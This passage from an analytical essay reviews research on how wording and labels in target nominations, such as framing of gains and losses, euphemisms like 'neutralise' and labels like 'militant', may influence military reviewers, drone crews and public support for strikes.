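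Holbrook's participants showed a large effect even though they could take as long as they liked, so time pressure isn't necessary. Time pressure probably does make a difference when there is something to check. Taylor's officers had a moment to recognise a phone, while some of the Australian trainees complained that the clips were too slow to feel urgent. Sources disagree about how much time real reviewers have. *Black Box Warfare*, in a passage that a reader quotes on Schneier's site, cites reports that Israeli operators approved some of Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong.

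Trust in the source matters too. The more intelligent Holbrook's participants thought the robot was, the more often they deferred to it. The cadets responded to an adviser's testing record, and the Israeli personnel responded to whether the adviser was human. These findings are consistent with each other if people rely on advice when they think the adviser knows better than they do, and if the experiments created that belief to very different degrees.

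Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Most of these laboratory aids were wrong far more often than an armed force would accept. A reviewer who has seen hundreds of correct nominations may therefore be much less alert to the next wrong one than a trainee who has just seen a camera labelled as a gun.

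The experiments also provide little evidence about omissions, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. In Kabul, the watchers missed a child who was visible on the video. A display that labels weapons reliably but never labels children might make such errors more likely. Testing this would require counting what people overlook when no label appears.

For nominations, the most important question is whether a reviewer can check the label. "Armed" describes something a camera may be able to see, so the Australian result is a reasonable guide when the footage is good and the reviewer has time to watch it. "Operative" describes a man's role in an organisation, which a reviewer can't confirm by looking at him. In that respect the reviewer is closer to Holbrook's students, although a reviewer with the intelligence file can examine the evidence behind the label, which the students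 couldn't do.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments gave real target reviewers the same evidence with "militant" in some files and a neutral word in others. Taylor and Johnson varied factual claims about a weapon, Holbrook varied whether a machine agreed, and the Australian researchers varied whether a label was accurate. Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2021) came closer in *What I don't know can hurt you*. They found that people find collateral deaths more acceptable when the bystanders are unidentified, but that finding is about what people know of the bystanders, not the word used for the target.

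The evidence therefore supports two of the three ways a label might influence a reviewer. People use labels as information, sometimes too cautiously, and they sometimes trust a source far more than it deserves. These experiments did not test whether the connotations of "militant" have any further effect. A test would have to present the two words as equivalent. It would also have to include targets that reviewers should reject, because otherwise a rise in approvals could be an improvement.

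It would also need many more people than the Australian study. If half of the reviewers approved a nomination with the neutral word, the study would need about 1,570 reviewers for each word, making one decision each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of five percentage points. *Black Box Warfare* had 2,015 participants, so a sample of roughly the right size is possible. If each of them had judged one nomination, half with each word, that study would have had the same chance of detecting a gap of about six points.

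## Does it matter whether a strike is described by what it gains or by what it loses?

In experiments, describing the same outcomes as lives saved or as deaths changes many people's choices, typically moving the share who choose a given option by about 25 percentage points. But participants were choosing between a sure outcome and a gamble, and few target nominations offer that choice. Researchers have also tested very few soldiers. How far the finding applies to target nominations depends partly on why the wording has an effect, which psychologists still dispute.

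### Prospect theory

The usual explanation is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose under risk. The older theory, expected utility, assumes that people judge final outcomes, such as how many people are alive at the end. Prospect theory departs from it in four ways.

People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they have now or what they expected. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) gives the example of a gambler who has lost $140 at the races and is considering a $10 bet on a long shot. The bet offers a gain of $140 or a loss of $10 relative to the money he has now, but a chance to break even or a loss of $150 relative to what he had at the start of the day. The theory predicts that he is more likely to bet if he uses the start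 of the day as his reference point.

People also show diminishing sensitivity, meaning that each further unit matters less. The difference between gaining $10 and $20 feels larger than the difference between gaining $110 and $120, and the same holds for losses. Loss aversion means that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Finally, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones, which makes a sure gain especially attractive and a sure loss especially unattractive.

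The reference point, diminishing sensitivity and loss aversion can be written as one value function. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, gives the version that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to people's choices in 1992, where x is the gain or loss:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent of 0.88 is below 1, which produces diminishing sensitivity. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion. A later meta-analysis of more than 600 estimates of this factor found an average of 1.955.

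### The 600-lives problem

Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and a programme with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

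Both groups chose between the same two programmes, but 72 per cent chose the sure option when it was described as saving 200 people, and only 22 per cent chose it when it was described as resulting in 400 deaths.

On average, 200 people survive under either programme, so a person who only counted lives would be indifferent. The value function favours the certain programme when outcomes are described as lives saved, and the gamble when they are described as lives lost. The table uses the stated probabilities unweighted and leaves out the factor of 2.25 for now.

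| Wording | Score of the sure option | Score of the gamble | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200^0.88 ≈ 106 | ⅓ × 600^0.88 ≈ 93 | Sure option |
| Deaths | −(400^0.88) ≈ −195 | −⅔ × 600^0.88 ≈ −186 | Gamble |

Saving 600 people scores 278, which is less than three times the score for saving 200, so a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth less than saving 200 for sure. Losing 600 is likewise less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400, so a two-thirds chance of losing 600 is better than losing 400 for sure.

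The curvature of the value function causes this reversal, though people often attribute it to loss aversion. Accounting for loss aversion multiplies both scores for deaths by 2.25, giving about −439 for the sure option and −418 for the gamble, so the gamble still scores higher. Probability weighting can widen the gap. If people treat a two-thirds chance as though it were 0.6, the gamble's original score for deaths improves from −186 to −167.

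### How large is the effect?

Later studies have mostly found a smaller gap than the original 50 points. Kühberger cites a 1999 meta-analysis of more than 40 studies using similar problems, in which 63 per cent chose the sure option when it saved lives or money and 41 per cent when it lost them. A 2022 experiment varied the topic, the numbers, the probabilities and the layout, and found an average gap of about 26 points.

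Researchers usually report the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis gave 0.31, and a 2018 update gave 0.52 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The Many Labs project, which reported all its results, found 0.60. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found 0.61 on a similar measure. A d of 0.60 roughly corresponds to 36 per cent of people choosing an option in one group and 64 per cent in the other.

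The wording still affected people's choices when they were living through a real epidemic. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* reports a framing effect of d = 0.69, significantly above the Many Labs figure.

The effect is among the best established in the psychology of choice, but it is a change in the share of people who choose each option and does not predict what any one person will choose. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested 1,697 US adults with problems about disease, drought, investment and wildfire. With the standard wordings, 24 per cent chose the gamble when the options described gains and 48 per cent when they described losses. A small majority therefore still chose the sure option in the loss version.

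### Does "200" mean "at least 200"?

David Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, doubts that these choices are inconsistent. In everyday language, "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" can mean that at least 400 will die. Saving at least 200 of the 600 people is better than letting at least 400 die, so someone who reads the numbers this way has good reason to choose differently under the two wordings.

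Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, describes a test of this using a scenario in which 600 people are at risk in a war zone. When participants were asked how they had read the number in the sure option, 64 per cent answered "at least", 30 per cent "exactly" and 6 per cent "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who had read it as "at least".

That comparison is weaker than it looks because Mandel could not randomly assign people to an interpretation. Those who read "200" as exact may differ from the others in ways that also make them less sensitive to wording. Some people may also have reported whichever reading fit their choice.

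Adding the word "exactly" to the options is a better test. When Mandel did so, the gap between the two framings in choices of the sure option fell from 32 points to 16, but the change was not statistically significant. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) repeated the experiment in *Exactly* with about 98 people in each condition, compared with Mandel's 38, and found a strong framing effect despite the added word. A colleague who had used "exactly" in class for years reported that 63 per cent chose the sure option when it was described by lives saved and 25 per cent when it was described by deaths.

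Another way to remove the ambiguity is to spell out what happens to everyone. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400 people, whereas the gamble's description gives both possible results. Mandel found no framing effect when he completed the descriptions, and neither did several other small studies. But DeKay gave this version to 477 people and still found a gap of about 10 points. The experiment confirmed a result from DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, and also tested what happens when other parts of the description are missing. The table gives some of the results, illustrated with the 600-lives problem.

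| Sure option | Gamble | Chose the gamble, gain wording | Chose the gamble, loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "200 saved" or "400 die" | Both possible results | 24% | 48% |
| Both the survivors and the dead | Both possible results | 25% | 35% |
| "200 saved" or "400 die" | Only "⅓ chance 600 saved" or "⅔ chance 600 die" | 37% | 30% |
| "200 saved" or "400 die" | Only "⅔ chance none saved" or "⅓ chance none die" | 11% | 82% |

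Mandel therefore seems to be partly right. Complete descriptions removed more than half of the standard effect. But completing a description also changes how good or bad the sure option sounds, so removing ambiguity may not explain the whole reduction.

The last two rows are a problem for prospect theory. If someone fills in the missing half of the gamble, the numbers are the same as before, so the value function gives the same scores. Yet leaving out one half slightly reversed the effect, and leaving out the other produced a swing of 71 points.

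Two rival theories explain this pattern better. According to fuzzy-trace theory, people reduce the numbers to a gist, such as "some people are saved" versus "some are saved or none are". In the explicated valence account, people compare how positive the descriptions are, so they prefer a sure option with only good news to a gamble with good and bad news. DeKay found that both predicted the choices reasonably well. Only a version of the explicated valence account also explained the remaining 10 points, by assuming that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved".

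If these theories are right, what a nomination leaves out may affect the decision more than whether it is worded with "survive" or "die". A nomination that gives the chance that a strike harms nobody, but not the chance that it kills a family, resembles the incomplete gambles in the table.

### What a choice of words reveals

Another defence of the participants is that wording carries information. People tend to describe something by whichever property is higher than they expected. For example, someone who calls a glass half full has often just watched it being filled. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie, whose work Kühberger describes, call this information leakage. On their account, "200 people will be saved" suggests that 200 is a good result, and a listener who infers this is behaving sensibly.

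*On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* adds that the reference point a speaker communicates in this way is unrelated to the one in prospect theory, which does not deal with communication between people. A reviewer might therefore respond to a frame without any peculiar attitude to gains and losses. Suppose an analyst who has assessed hundreds of buildings writes "seven of the ten civilians will survive" but could just as easily have written "three will die". The reviewer could reasonably conclude that the analyst considers the expected death toll low.

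The best reply to this defence depends on who chose the words. If software prints "seven of the ten will survive" in every entry because a programmer designed the form that way, the choice of wording carries no information about this building. A reviewer who still takes it as encouragement is mistaken, but may not know how the wording was chosen, and reading meaning into word choice works well in most conversations.

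*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* similarly distinguishes breaking a rule of rationality in a contrived experiment from making a consequential mistake in natural conditions. The first does not prove the second. For targeting, the 600-lives results alone can't show that reviewers decide badly, and a good explanation of why people respond to frames can't show that their responses are harmless.

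### A 90 per cent chance of no harm

Suppose one version of a nomination gives a "90% chance that no civilian is harmed" and another gives a "10% chance that a civilian is harmed". The two are equivalent as long as "a civilian" means at least one. This is attribute framing, because both versions describe the same feature of one strike. The standard example is minced beef described as 80% lean or 20% fat. Risky-choice framing would involve a choice between a sure option and a gamble, which neither version presents.

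The common explanation for this case, which prospect theory was not designed for, is that a positive description brings positive associations to mind. This suggests that reviewers would look more favourably on a strike with the 90 per cent line.

Whether reviewers would approve the strike more often is harder to predict. Kühberger knew of only one meta-analysis, covering 25 studies of food. Positive wording had a large effect on people's attitudes to the food (d = 0.82) but almost none on what they intended to do about it (d = 0.05). If reviewers behaved similarly, the 90 per cent line would make a strike seem more acceptable without producing many more approvals. Food is a poor model for a strike, however. The effect of wording shrinks or disappears when people taste the food, and reviewers cannot try out a strike.

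Goal framing, a different technique, describes either the benefits of doing something or the losses from not doing it. The threat statement in the invented nomination is a warning that the man will help to fire rockets at a friendly base if he remains free. It could instead be a promise that killing him will protect the base.

Prospect theory predicts a large effect here, this time because of loss aversion. Suppose three soldiers will die unless the force strikes, the strike will kill three civilians, and the commander values all six lives equally. If the entry reads "striking will save three soldiers", the strike scores 3^0.88, or about 2.6, for the soldiers and −2.25 × 3^0.88, or about −5.9, for the civilians. The total is −3.3 and waiting scores zero, so the commander holds fire. If the entry reads "waiting will cost three soldiers", waiting scores −5.9 for the soldiers and striking scores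 −5.9 for the civilians, so the commander has no preference between them.

Experiments give little support to such a strong prediction. Most of them tested health messages, for example by comparing one that stresses the benefits of a screening test with one that stresses the dangers of missing it. The meta-analyses that Kühberger reviews found mostly insignificant results and very small effects, with a d of about 0.10 in the earlier ones. A threat statement may influence commanders because of the threat it reports, but there is no good evidence that wording it as a loss adds much.

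### Soldiers or civilians

The sentences "soldiers may die if we wait" and "civilians may die if we strike" present two sides of the same decision, but they are emphasis frames because they concern different people and different actions, and either could be true while the other is false. A commander who responds differently to each is therefore not being inconsistent.

Both sentences describe losses. Prospect theory predicts that people who see only losses will gamble to avoid a sure one, so whether describing losses leads to more strikes depends on which option feels sure.

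Suppose that striking will certainly kill three civilians, while waiting carries a one-in-three chance that rockets kill nine soldiers. Again the commander values every life equally. Before multiplying by the factor of 2.25, striking scores −(3^0.88), or about −2.6, and waiting scores −⅓ × 9^0.88, or about −2.3, so the commander waits. If instead waiting will certainly let rockets kill three soldiers, while striking carries a one-in-three chance of killing nine civilians, the scores swap and the commander strikes, even though the expected number of deaths is three for every option in both cases.

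Most real choices have no sure option, because intelligence about the threat and the civilians is uncertain. But a description can make an outcome feel surer than it is. Tversky and Kahneman found that most people preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 100 lives to a sure loss of 75. When they divided both probabilities by ten, most people preferred a 10 per cent chance of losing 75 lives to an 8 per cent chance of losing 100.

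Tversky and Kahneman then presented these small risks in a different way. An epidemic would kill people only if a particular virus was involved, and the chance of that was 10 per cent. If it was involved, one programme meant a sure loss of 75 lives and the other an 80 per cent chance of losing 100. The overall risks were again 10 and 8 per cent, but people ignored the condition and chose as though the loss of 75 were sure. They call this the pseudocertainty effect.

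The invented nomination invites the same error. Its threat statement says that the man "will" help to fire rockets, but this depends on his belonging to the rocket unit, and the chain of evidence for his membership had only a 51 per cent chance of being sound. A commander who forgets this condition will see waiting as a sure loss and may accept a large risk to avoid it, including the risk of killing the wrong man. Nobody has tested this effect on targeting staff, but it follows more directly from the original experiments than any general claim that loss wording makes commanders aggressive.

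The form of the numbers may matter as well. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* notes that framing effects on risk-taking change when the outcomes are improbable, or when the description gives a percentage of lives instead of a number. Many nominations would involve small probabilities and percentages, so results from the 600-lives problem may not apply to them.

### Officers and other professionals

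Researchers have asked whether soldiers behave as prospect theory predicts since at least Hayden and Thomas's *Risk, decision frames, and experience* (1982). Haerem, Kuvaas and colleagues returned to the question in *Do military decision makers behave as predicted by prospect theory?* (2011). Hayden and Thomas surveyed about 300 US Army officers and concluded that they took more risks in combat decisions than in financial ones, with some tendency for senior officers to take relatively more than junior officers. This suggests that a result about money may be a poor guide to what the same officer would do in combat. The survey doesn't show how officers respond to two wordings of one decision, because the "frames" it compared were areas of life.

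Professional experience does not seem to remove the effect of wording. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intelligence Agents May Be Prone to Irrational Decision Making* describes a study in which 36 agents from an unnamed US federal agency made 30 decisions worded as gains or losses. The agents showed larger framing biases than college students and were more confident in their choices. They resemble targeting staff more than students do, but 36 people from one agency can't represent the profession.

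Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, tested 1,337 people in Norway, including financial advisers, hospital managers and local government leaders. Most of the problems they were given came from their own work, such as pensions and layoffs. In all four experiments, participants took more risks when the options were described as losses, whether they were deciding for themselves or someone else. Every participant answered both versions, one after the other, so having just seen the same problem in the other wording didn't remove the effect.

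The most relevant military evidence comes from Roblyer's *When Do Their Casualties Count?* (2009). In one experiment, 187 US officers and defence civilians, averaging about 15 years' service, considered an airstrike in a fictional war. The target was either a pair of low-level operatives or two deputy commanders, and the strike would probably kill either 5 or 30 civilians. Some participants read that US forces were winning the war, and others that they were losing. Roblyer expected participants told they were losing to take more risks, like a gambler trying to win back losses.

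Support for the strike clearly depended on who the targets were and how many civilians were at risk. It was 70 per cent for deputy commanders and 56 per cent for operatives, and 72 per cent with 5 civilians at risk and 54 per cent with 30. Being on the winning or losing side made no detectable difference overall. It did seem to matter in the hardest case, when the targets were deputy commanders and 30 civilians were at risk. In that case, 75 per cent of those on the losing side supported the strike, compared with 54 per cent of those on the winning side.

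Roblyer reports this difference as highly significant, but it comes from only about 56 people. A simple comparison of 75 and 54 per cent in groups that small would not reach the usual threshold for significance, and the result on a more sensitive measure of support fell just short of it (p = 0.053). The manipulation was also weak, since 22 per cent of participants could not correctly say whether their side was winning.

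After each piece of information, participants rated how strongly they leaned towards attacking, on a scale from −100 to +100. Just after reading about the war, the losing group averaged 64 and the winning group 27. Once they learned what the target was, the difference was no longer significant. A frame can apparently influence a first impression strongly and lose most of that influence once people learn concrete facts, though these participants had time to read the facts and a targeting cell might not.

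Roblyer also examined Israeli operations during the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, and treated deadly attacks on Israelis as a sign that the government felt it was losing. Six years of records fitted the theory, but they would also fit other explanations, such as retaliation or an increase in urgent targets after an attack.

Whether a side is losing a war is a matter of fact, so even Roblyer's experiment tested the reference point rather than two wordings of the same facts. *Shaping Choices* (2025), by Jang, Macedo Salas and McLaughlin, comes closer to testing wording. Its design combines positive or negative wording with either military jargon or AI-simplified language, in scenarios about a high-value target or the disarming of a roadside bomb. The researchers expect people to be more willing to comply when the wording is positive and simplified. Their abstract,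 published in October 2025, describes what participants "will" do and reports no results.

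## Do euphemisms make killing easier to approve?

An analyst can ask a commander to approve "killing" a man, "neutralising" him or "prosecuting" the target, and all three requests may lead to the same missile strike. In experiments, people judge harmful acts less severely when the acts are described in milder words. But most of the acts in those experiments were torture, bribery or fraud, and research on drone crews has looked at how killing affects them rather than the words they use for it.

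### Moral disengagement

In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, the psychologist Albert Bandura (1999) tries to explain how people with ordinary consciences come to do terrible things. He argues that people usually refrain from cruelty because they expect to condemn themselves for it, but that this restraint works only when something activates it. He calls the ways people keep it inactive "moral disengagement". He describes eight such mechanisms, at least four of which bear on the wording of a nomination.

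Euphemistic labelling means giving a harmful act a respectable name. The claim is that people do more harm because the name keeps them from recognising the act as something they would condemn. Bandura cites a 1975 experiment by Diener and colleagues, in which people behaved much more cruelly when the experimenters described assault in sanitised terms than when they called it aggression.

In advantageous comparison, people compare a harmful act with something worse, so that doing harm looks like preventing it. Bandura describes an experiment in which Thomas Gilovich asked people how the United States should respond when a totalitarian state threatened a small country. They favoured more intervention when the crisis resembled Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler, than when it resembled Vietnam. The threat statement in a nomination also prompts a commander to compare the strike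 with the rockets it might prevent. Commanders have to make that comparison, so it becomes moral disengagement only when the threat is exaggerated or the alternatives to a strike are left out.

Diffusion of responsibility means that people feel less guilt when many of them share the work or decide as a group. Bandura thinks moral disengagement is easiest for intermediaries, who neither make the decision nor see its results, and much of a targeting staff fits that description. Wording can add to the effect by leaving out the person who acts, as in "the target was validated", so a reviewer can't tell from the sentence whom to ask.

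Dehumanisation weakens restraint by making victims seem less than human. In another 1975 experiment, Bandura and two colleagues let people punish a group of problem-solvers for poor performance by choosing how strong an electric shock to give them. The shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know that. They gave stronger shocks to people described in animal-like terms than to people described in humanising ones, and punished especially harshly when animal-like terms were combined with group responsibility.

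The 1975 experiment also included a neutral description, which is closer to the language of most nominations. The label "operative" omits everything else about a person but doesn't compare him to an animal, so the experiment's harshest condition is a poor guide to its effect. Webber (2014), in a doctoral thesis on dehumanisation and killing, also argues that weaknesses in earlier studies make it uncertain whether dehumanisation caused the behaviour observed.

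### What the military's words leave out

*Disengaging morality from robotic war* (Bandura, 2017) applies the theory to drones. Bandura lists terms borrowed from sport and gambling, including "baseball card" for a summary of intelligence on a suspect, and "touchdown" and "jackpot" for successful strikes. He calls this language playful and sanitised, and argues that a listener would not know from it that drone crews kill people.

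The table covers some of these terms and others in military use.

| Term | Plain meaning | What the term leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Prosecute" a target | Attack it | That someone may die |
| "Neutralise" | Stop a person or thing from operating | Whether this means killing, destroying or something milder |
| "Jackpot" | The strike got the intended person | The death |
| "Squirter" | Someone running from a strike | That this is a person, possibly a civilian |
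| "Bugsplat" | The predicted area of damage, or the people killed | The people |
| "Collateral damage" | Harm to civilians or their property | Whether the harm is to people or to buildings |
| "Bird" | Aircraft | Nothing relevant to the decision |

"Prosecute", "neutralise" and "jackpot" obscure the act, while "squirter", "bugsplat" and "collateral damage" obscure the person. Bandura also includes "bird" and "uninhabited aerial vehicle" among his examples, but these only name the aircraft, and people who use them are unlikely to forget that it carries missiles.

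Some of the other terms also have technical uses. An order to "neutralise" a radar allows jamming it instead of destroying it. "Jackpot" means a strike killed the intended person rather than somebody else, a distinction that "enemy killed in action" erased. "Collateral damage" is a bland phrase for dead civilians, but the estimation method named after it requires staff to look for civilian buildings near a target.

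"Bugsplat" is the ugliest of these words, but it was also the nickname of software that US planners used in 2003 to predict blast damage and limit civilian deaths. Planners can use a callous word and still take care to protect civilians. To judge a term, it's more useful to ask what its users must find out before they can use it than how it sounds.

### A year among the nuclear strategists

Carol Cohn's *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987) describes how she learned such a language. In 1984 she was one of 48 college teachers at a two-week summer workshop on nuclear strategy. She then spent a year at the university centre that studied it, attending lectures, interviewing students and talking with the analysts, many of whom she liked.

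The euphemisms shocked Carol Cohn at first. Nuclear analysts called the incineration of cities a "countervalue attack" and spoke of "clean bombs", which release more of their energy as blast and less as radiation. She learned their vocabulary and enjoyed using it, and the more she used it, the less nuclear war frightened her. Once she knew it well, she tried asking her questions in plain English, but the analysts treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. She switched to their terms, and they included her in long, interesting discussions. She found she could talk about the weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn.

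The language also limited what Cohn could discuss. It had no word for peace, and the nearest term, "strategic stability", referred to the numbers and types of weapons on each side. Anyone who said "peace" sounded like an activist. Cohn quotes an argument that if each missile carries one warhead and it takes two warheads to destroy an enemy missile, "the aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed". If both sides have 1,000 missiles, an attacker who fires them all destroys 500 and has none left. The conclusion holds if missiles are the only losses that count, but it leaves out the harm that 1,000 nuclear explosions would do to the country attacked.

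Cohn therefore doubted that better words would solve the problem. She thought making planners say "mass murder" instead of "collateral damage" might help a little, but they would still reason within a model that measured success by how many weapons survived. Other newcomers told her that they soon stopped noticing the language and came to think it wasn't the problem. She thought it was a mistake to dismiss their first impressions of it.

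Her account is good evidence of how euphemisms affect attention but weaker evidence of how they affect approval, because she never reports coming to favour a nuclear strike. It also cannot isolate the effect of the words. She learned them along with a set of theories, in comfortable surroundings, among people who had advised presidents, and she acknowledges that the setting was part of the appeal. Targeting staff also often watch the people they may kill, whereas the strategists at the centre could discuss destroying a city without having to look at it.

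Her point about the limits of a vocabulary does apply here. The invented nomination has a field for expected civilian deaths, so a reviewer can easily raise them. But it has no field for the chance that the man is a night watchman, and replacing "neutralise" with "kill" would not add one.

### When only the wording changes

Experiments can separate the effect of the words from that of the setting. In *Controlling the narrative* (2021), Walker, Turpin and colleagues asked 1,906 US residents to evaluate actions described in agreeable or disagreeable terms, such as "enhanced interrogation" or "torture". Participants rated the actions more favourably when the terms were agreeable. When the researchers made the actions less ambiguous, the effect shrank but didn't disappear.

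Walker's (2023) doctoral thesis, *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers*, covers eight experiments with 4,828 people. Participants judged both kinds of description, including the euphemisms, largely truthful, and considered the speakers considerably more trustworthy and moral than liars. If reviewers react the same way, they might challenge an analyst who misstated the evidence but not one who described a killing in soft language.

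Two other groups of researchers report similar results. Ohio Forum reports that psychologists Kimberly Rios and Dominik Mischkowski found less support for practices used on terrorist suspects when these were called "torture" rather than "enhanced interrogation". *Euphemism as a Powerful Framing Device That Influences Moral Judgments* covers studies with 3,081 participants in total, in which euphemisms for bribery and fraud made the offences seem less serious and reduced people's wish to see them punished.

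The direction of the effect is well supported, but experiments with large samples can detect very small shifts. With 1,000 people in each of two groups, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about one-eighth of a standard deviation, which would hardly be noticeable in any one person. A statistically reliable effect on ratings might therefore change few decisions.

The paired terms may also differ in meaning. "Torture" is a crime under international law, and "enhanced interrogation" might bring to mind anything from shouting to near-drowning. People who don't know which methods were used can reasonably judge the two differently. This probably explains why added detail reduced the effect. The remaining effect may come from the words' connotations or from details people still had to guess.

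These experiments are the closest so far to a test of whether the connotations of "operative" influence a reviewer. They suggest that connotations could matter most when a nomination contains little other information. A reviewer with the call records, the video and the casualty estimate has less to imagine than one who reads only "operative, likely, neutralise". But even a reviewer with only those words is a professional who knows what "neutralise" means. The word may have softened the idea of killing when the reviewer first heard it, but it may have no effect after hundreds of repetitions.

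### Do drone crews disengage?

In the largest of these interview studies of drone crews, Lieutenant Colonel Joseph Campo of the US Air Force interviewed 111 pilots and sensor operators from 13 squadrons, all of whom had killed people with Predator or Reaper drones. Some psychological response to their first strike was reported by 94 per cent, though responses included satisfaction as well as distress. More than a fifth of those who had an emotional response reported both positive and negative feelings. Crews were three to seven times more likely to report negative emotions after a mission that endangered friendly troops, or that harmed or nearly harmed bystanders, than after a first kill.

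About 4 per cent of Campo's interviewees, or four or five people, had avoided a strike because they did not want to kill, and half of them had hidden this from their superiors. C4ISRNET's *RPA crews react emotionally to combat, study finds* (2015) reports that the pilots also told Campo they were responsible for carrying out the mission seriously. This is the opposite of diffused responsibility, but an officer would be expected to say it to another officer. Campo asked about emotions, relationships, video quality and how long crews had watched their targets, but not about what crews called the people they killed, so the study can't show whether euphemisms made a difference.

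Lee (2017) argues in *Drone crews and moral engagement* that British Reaper crews are morally engaged, drawing on interviews with 72 members of the Reaper community and on strikes he watched live. Crews regularly refused shots that could have killed civilians, even when this meant watching friendly soldiers come under fire. One pilot described following a man for weeks, seeing him play with his children, and then watching the family receive his body.

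Bandura (2017), in *Moral disengagement revisited*, replied that soldiers can be morally committed to a mission and still disengage from the killing it requires. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test on crews, because distress would count as engagement and calm as disengagement. Lee and Bandura also disagreed about a remark by a British sensor operator, who had called Islamic State fighters the easiest enemy he would ever fight, because of their atrocities. Lee considered this a legitimate moral comparison, and Bandura considered it dehumanisation.

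A study of soldiers comes closer to measuring language. In *On moral grounds* (2020), de Graaff, Giebels and Verweij interviewed 45 servicemen about moral dilemmas on deployment and coded their answers for signs of moral disengagement. Servicemen with higher moral awareness offered more justifications for their own behaviour, even though the theory treats such justifications as a sign of moral disengagement. But the interviews recorded how the men talked about past conduct, so they cannot show whether different words beforehand would have changed it.

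Questionnaires have a similar limitation. The Pathways Study's *Moral Disengagement* measure uses a 32-item scale with a section on euphemistic language, but the scale records people's attitudes, not how they respond to a euphemism someone else wrote.

### Cause, symptom or protection?

On the sceptical view, people who are willing to kill develop a language for it, and that language changes little. Some of Bandura's own material fits this view. He describes a prison guard who strapped condemned men into the gas chamber at 126 executions and called the extra pay money for "baby-sitting". The guard said he used to think about the work when he got home, but eventually it became "just another job". Repetition could have produced both his calm and his euphemism. Bandura also observes that people who prefer a violent option tend to judge the threat as graver, in which case the preference comes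 before the description.

Walker's participants were randomly assigned the words they read, which rules out this explanation for them. It could still apply to targeting staff, who learn the vocabulary as they learn the job.

Defenders of military jargon can also argue that short, fixed terms prevent mistakes on a crowded radio channel. In Uruzgan, "possible children" became "adolescent" as the description passed from one person to the next, and a required term for anyone who might be under 18 could have prevented that. This is a good argument for defined terms, but they don't have to be euphemisms, since "child" and "kill" are shorter than "adolescent" and "neutralise".

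The argument that euphemisms protect crews is harder to answer. Bandura himself accepts that disengagement lets soldiers do horrible work without being "emotionally devastated". The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2014), writing about "enhanced interrogation", considers the same effect harmful because euphemism dulls the distress of people whose job is to inflict pain. Whether the effect is good depends on whether the distress would have stopped something wrong or only hurt a person who had acted properly.

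It's uncertain how much protection euphemisms provide. *Soldiers in combat can kill without moral injury* (Young, 2025) summarises a large Norwegian study, which found that the effect of killing on soldiers' wellbeing depended more on the context, such as combat or peacekeeping, than on the act itself. In Campo's interviews, crews from squadrons that didn't usually socialise after missions were more than three times as likely to report negative emotions after a first strike. This is only a correlation, but it suggests ways to support crews without changing the wording of the nomination. The people who need protection are also often not the people who need plain words, so a commander could read "kill" in the file while the crew used a brevity code on the radio.

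Several kinds of evidence could separate these explanations, including an experiment that compares approvals of nominations worded with "kill" and with "neutralise". A difference would show that the verb has an effect of its own. The same design would work equally well for "militant" and a neutral noun, but nobody has yet run that experiment.

To find out whether recruits adopt the slang before or after their willingness to strike changes, researchers would have to follow them from before their training and record when each happens. Researchers could also compare errors, approvals and distress in a unit that replaced its euphemisms on a known date with those in units that kept theirs. The US defence act for 2026 has ordered a study of drone crews' mental health, including moral injury, according to SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*. Adding questions about the words crews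 use would cost little, although answers collected at a single time could not show whether the words or the distress came first.

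## Do target labels change public support for drone strikes?

Describing the targets of drone strikes differently can change how many people support the strikes, but in the experiments with the largest changes, the new description also gave people new facts. The participants were members of the public, who don't approve targets, but public opinion affects what leaders allow and therefore the rules reviewers work under. Surveys also let researchers randomise wording across hundreds or thousands of people, whereas Roblyer's most striking result about US officers came from about 56.

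Former CIA director Michael Hayden doubted that any president could keep up a practice such as drone strikes without broad popular support, according to OpenGlobalRights' *International law and US public support for drone strikes*. In *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022), Paul Lushenko argues that public anger over civilian deaths in Pakistan encouraged Obama to adopt the May 2013 policy requiring near certainty that a strike would kill no civilians.

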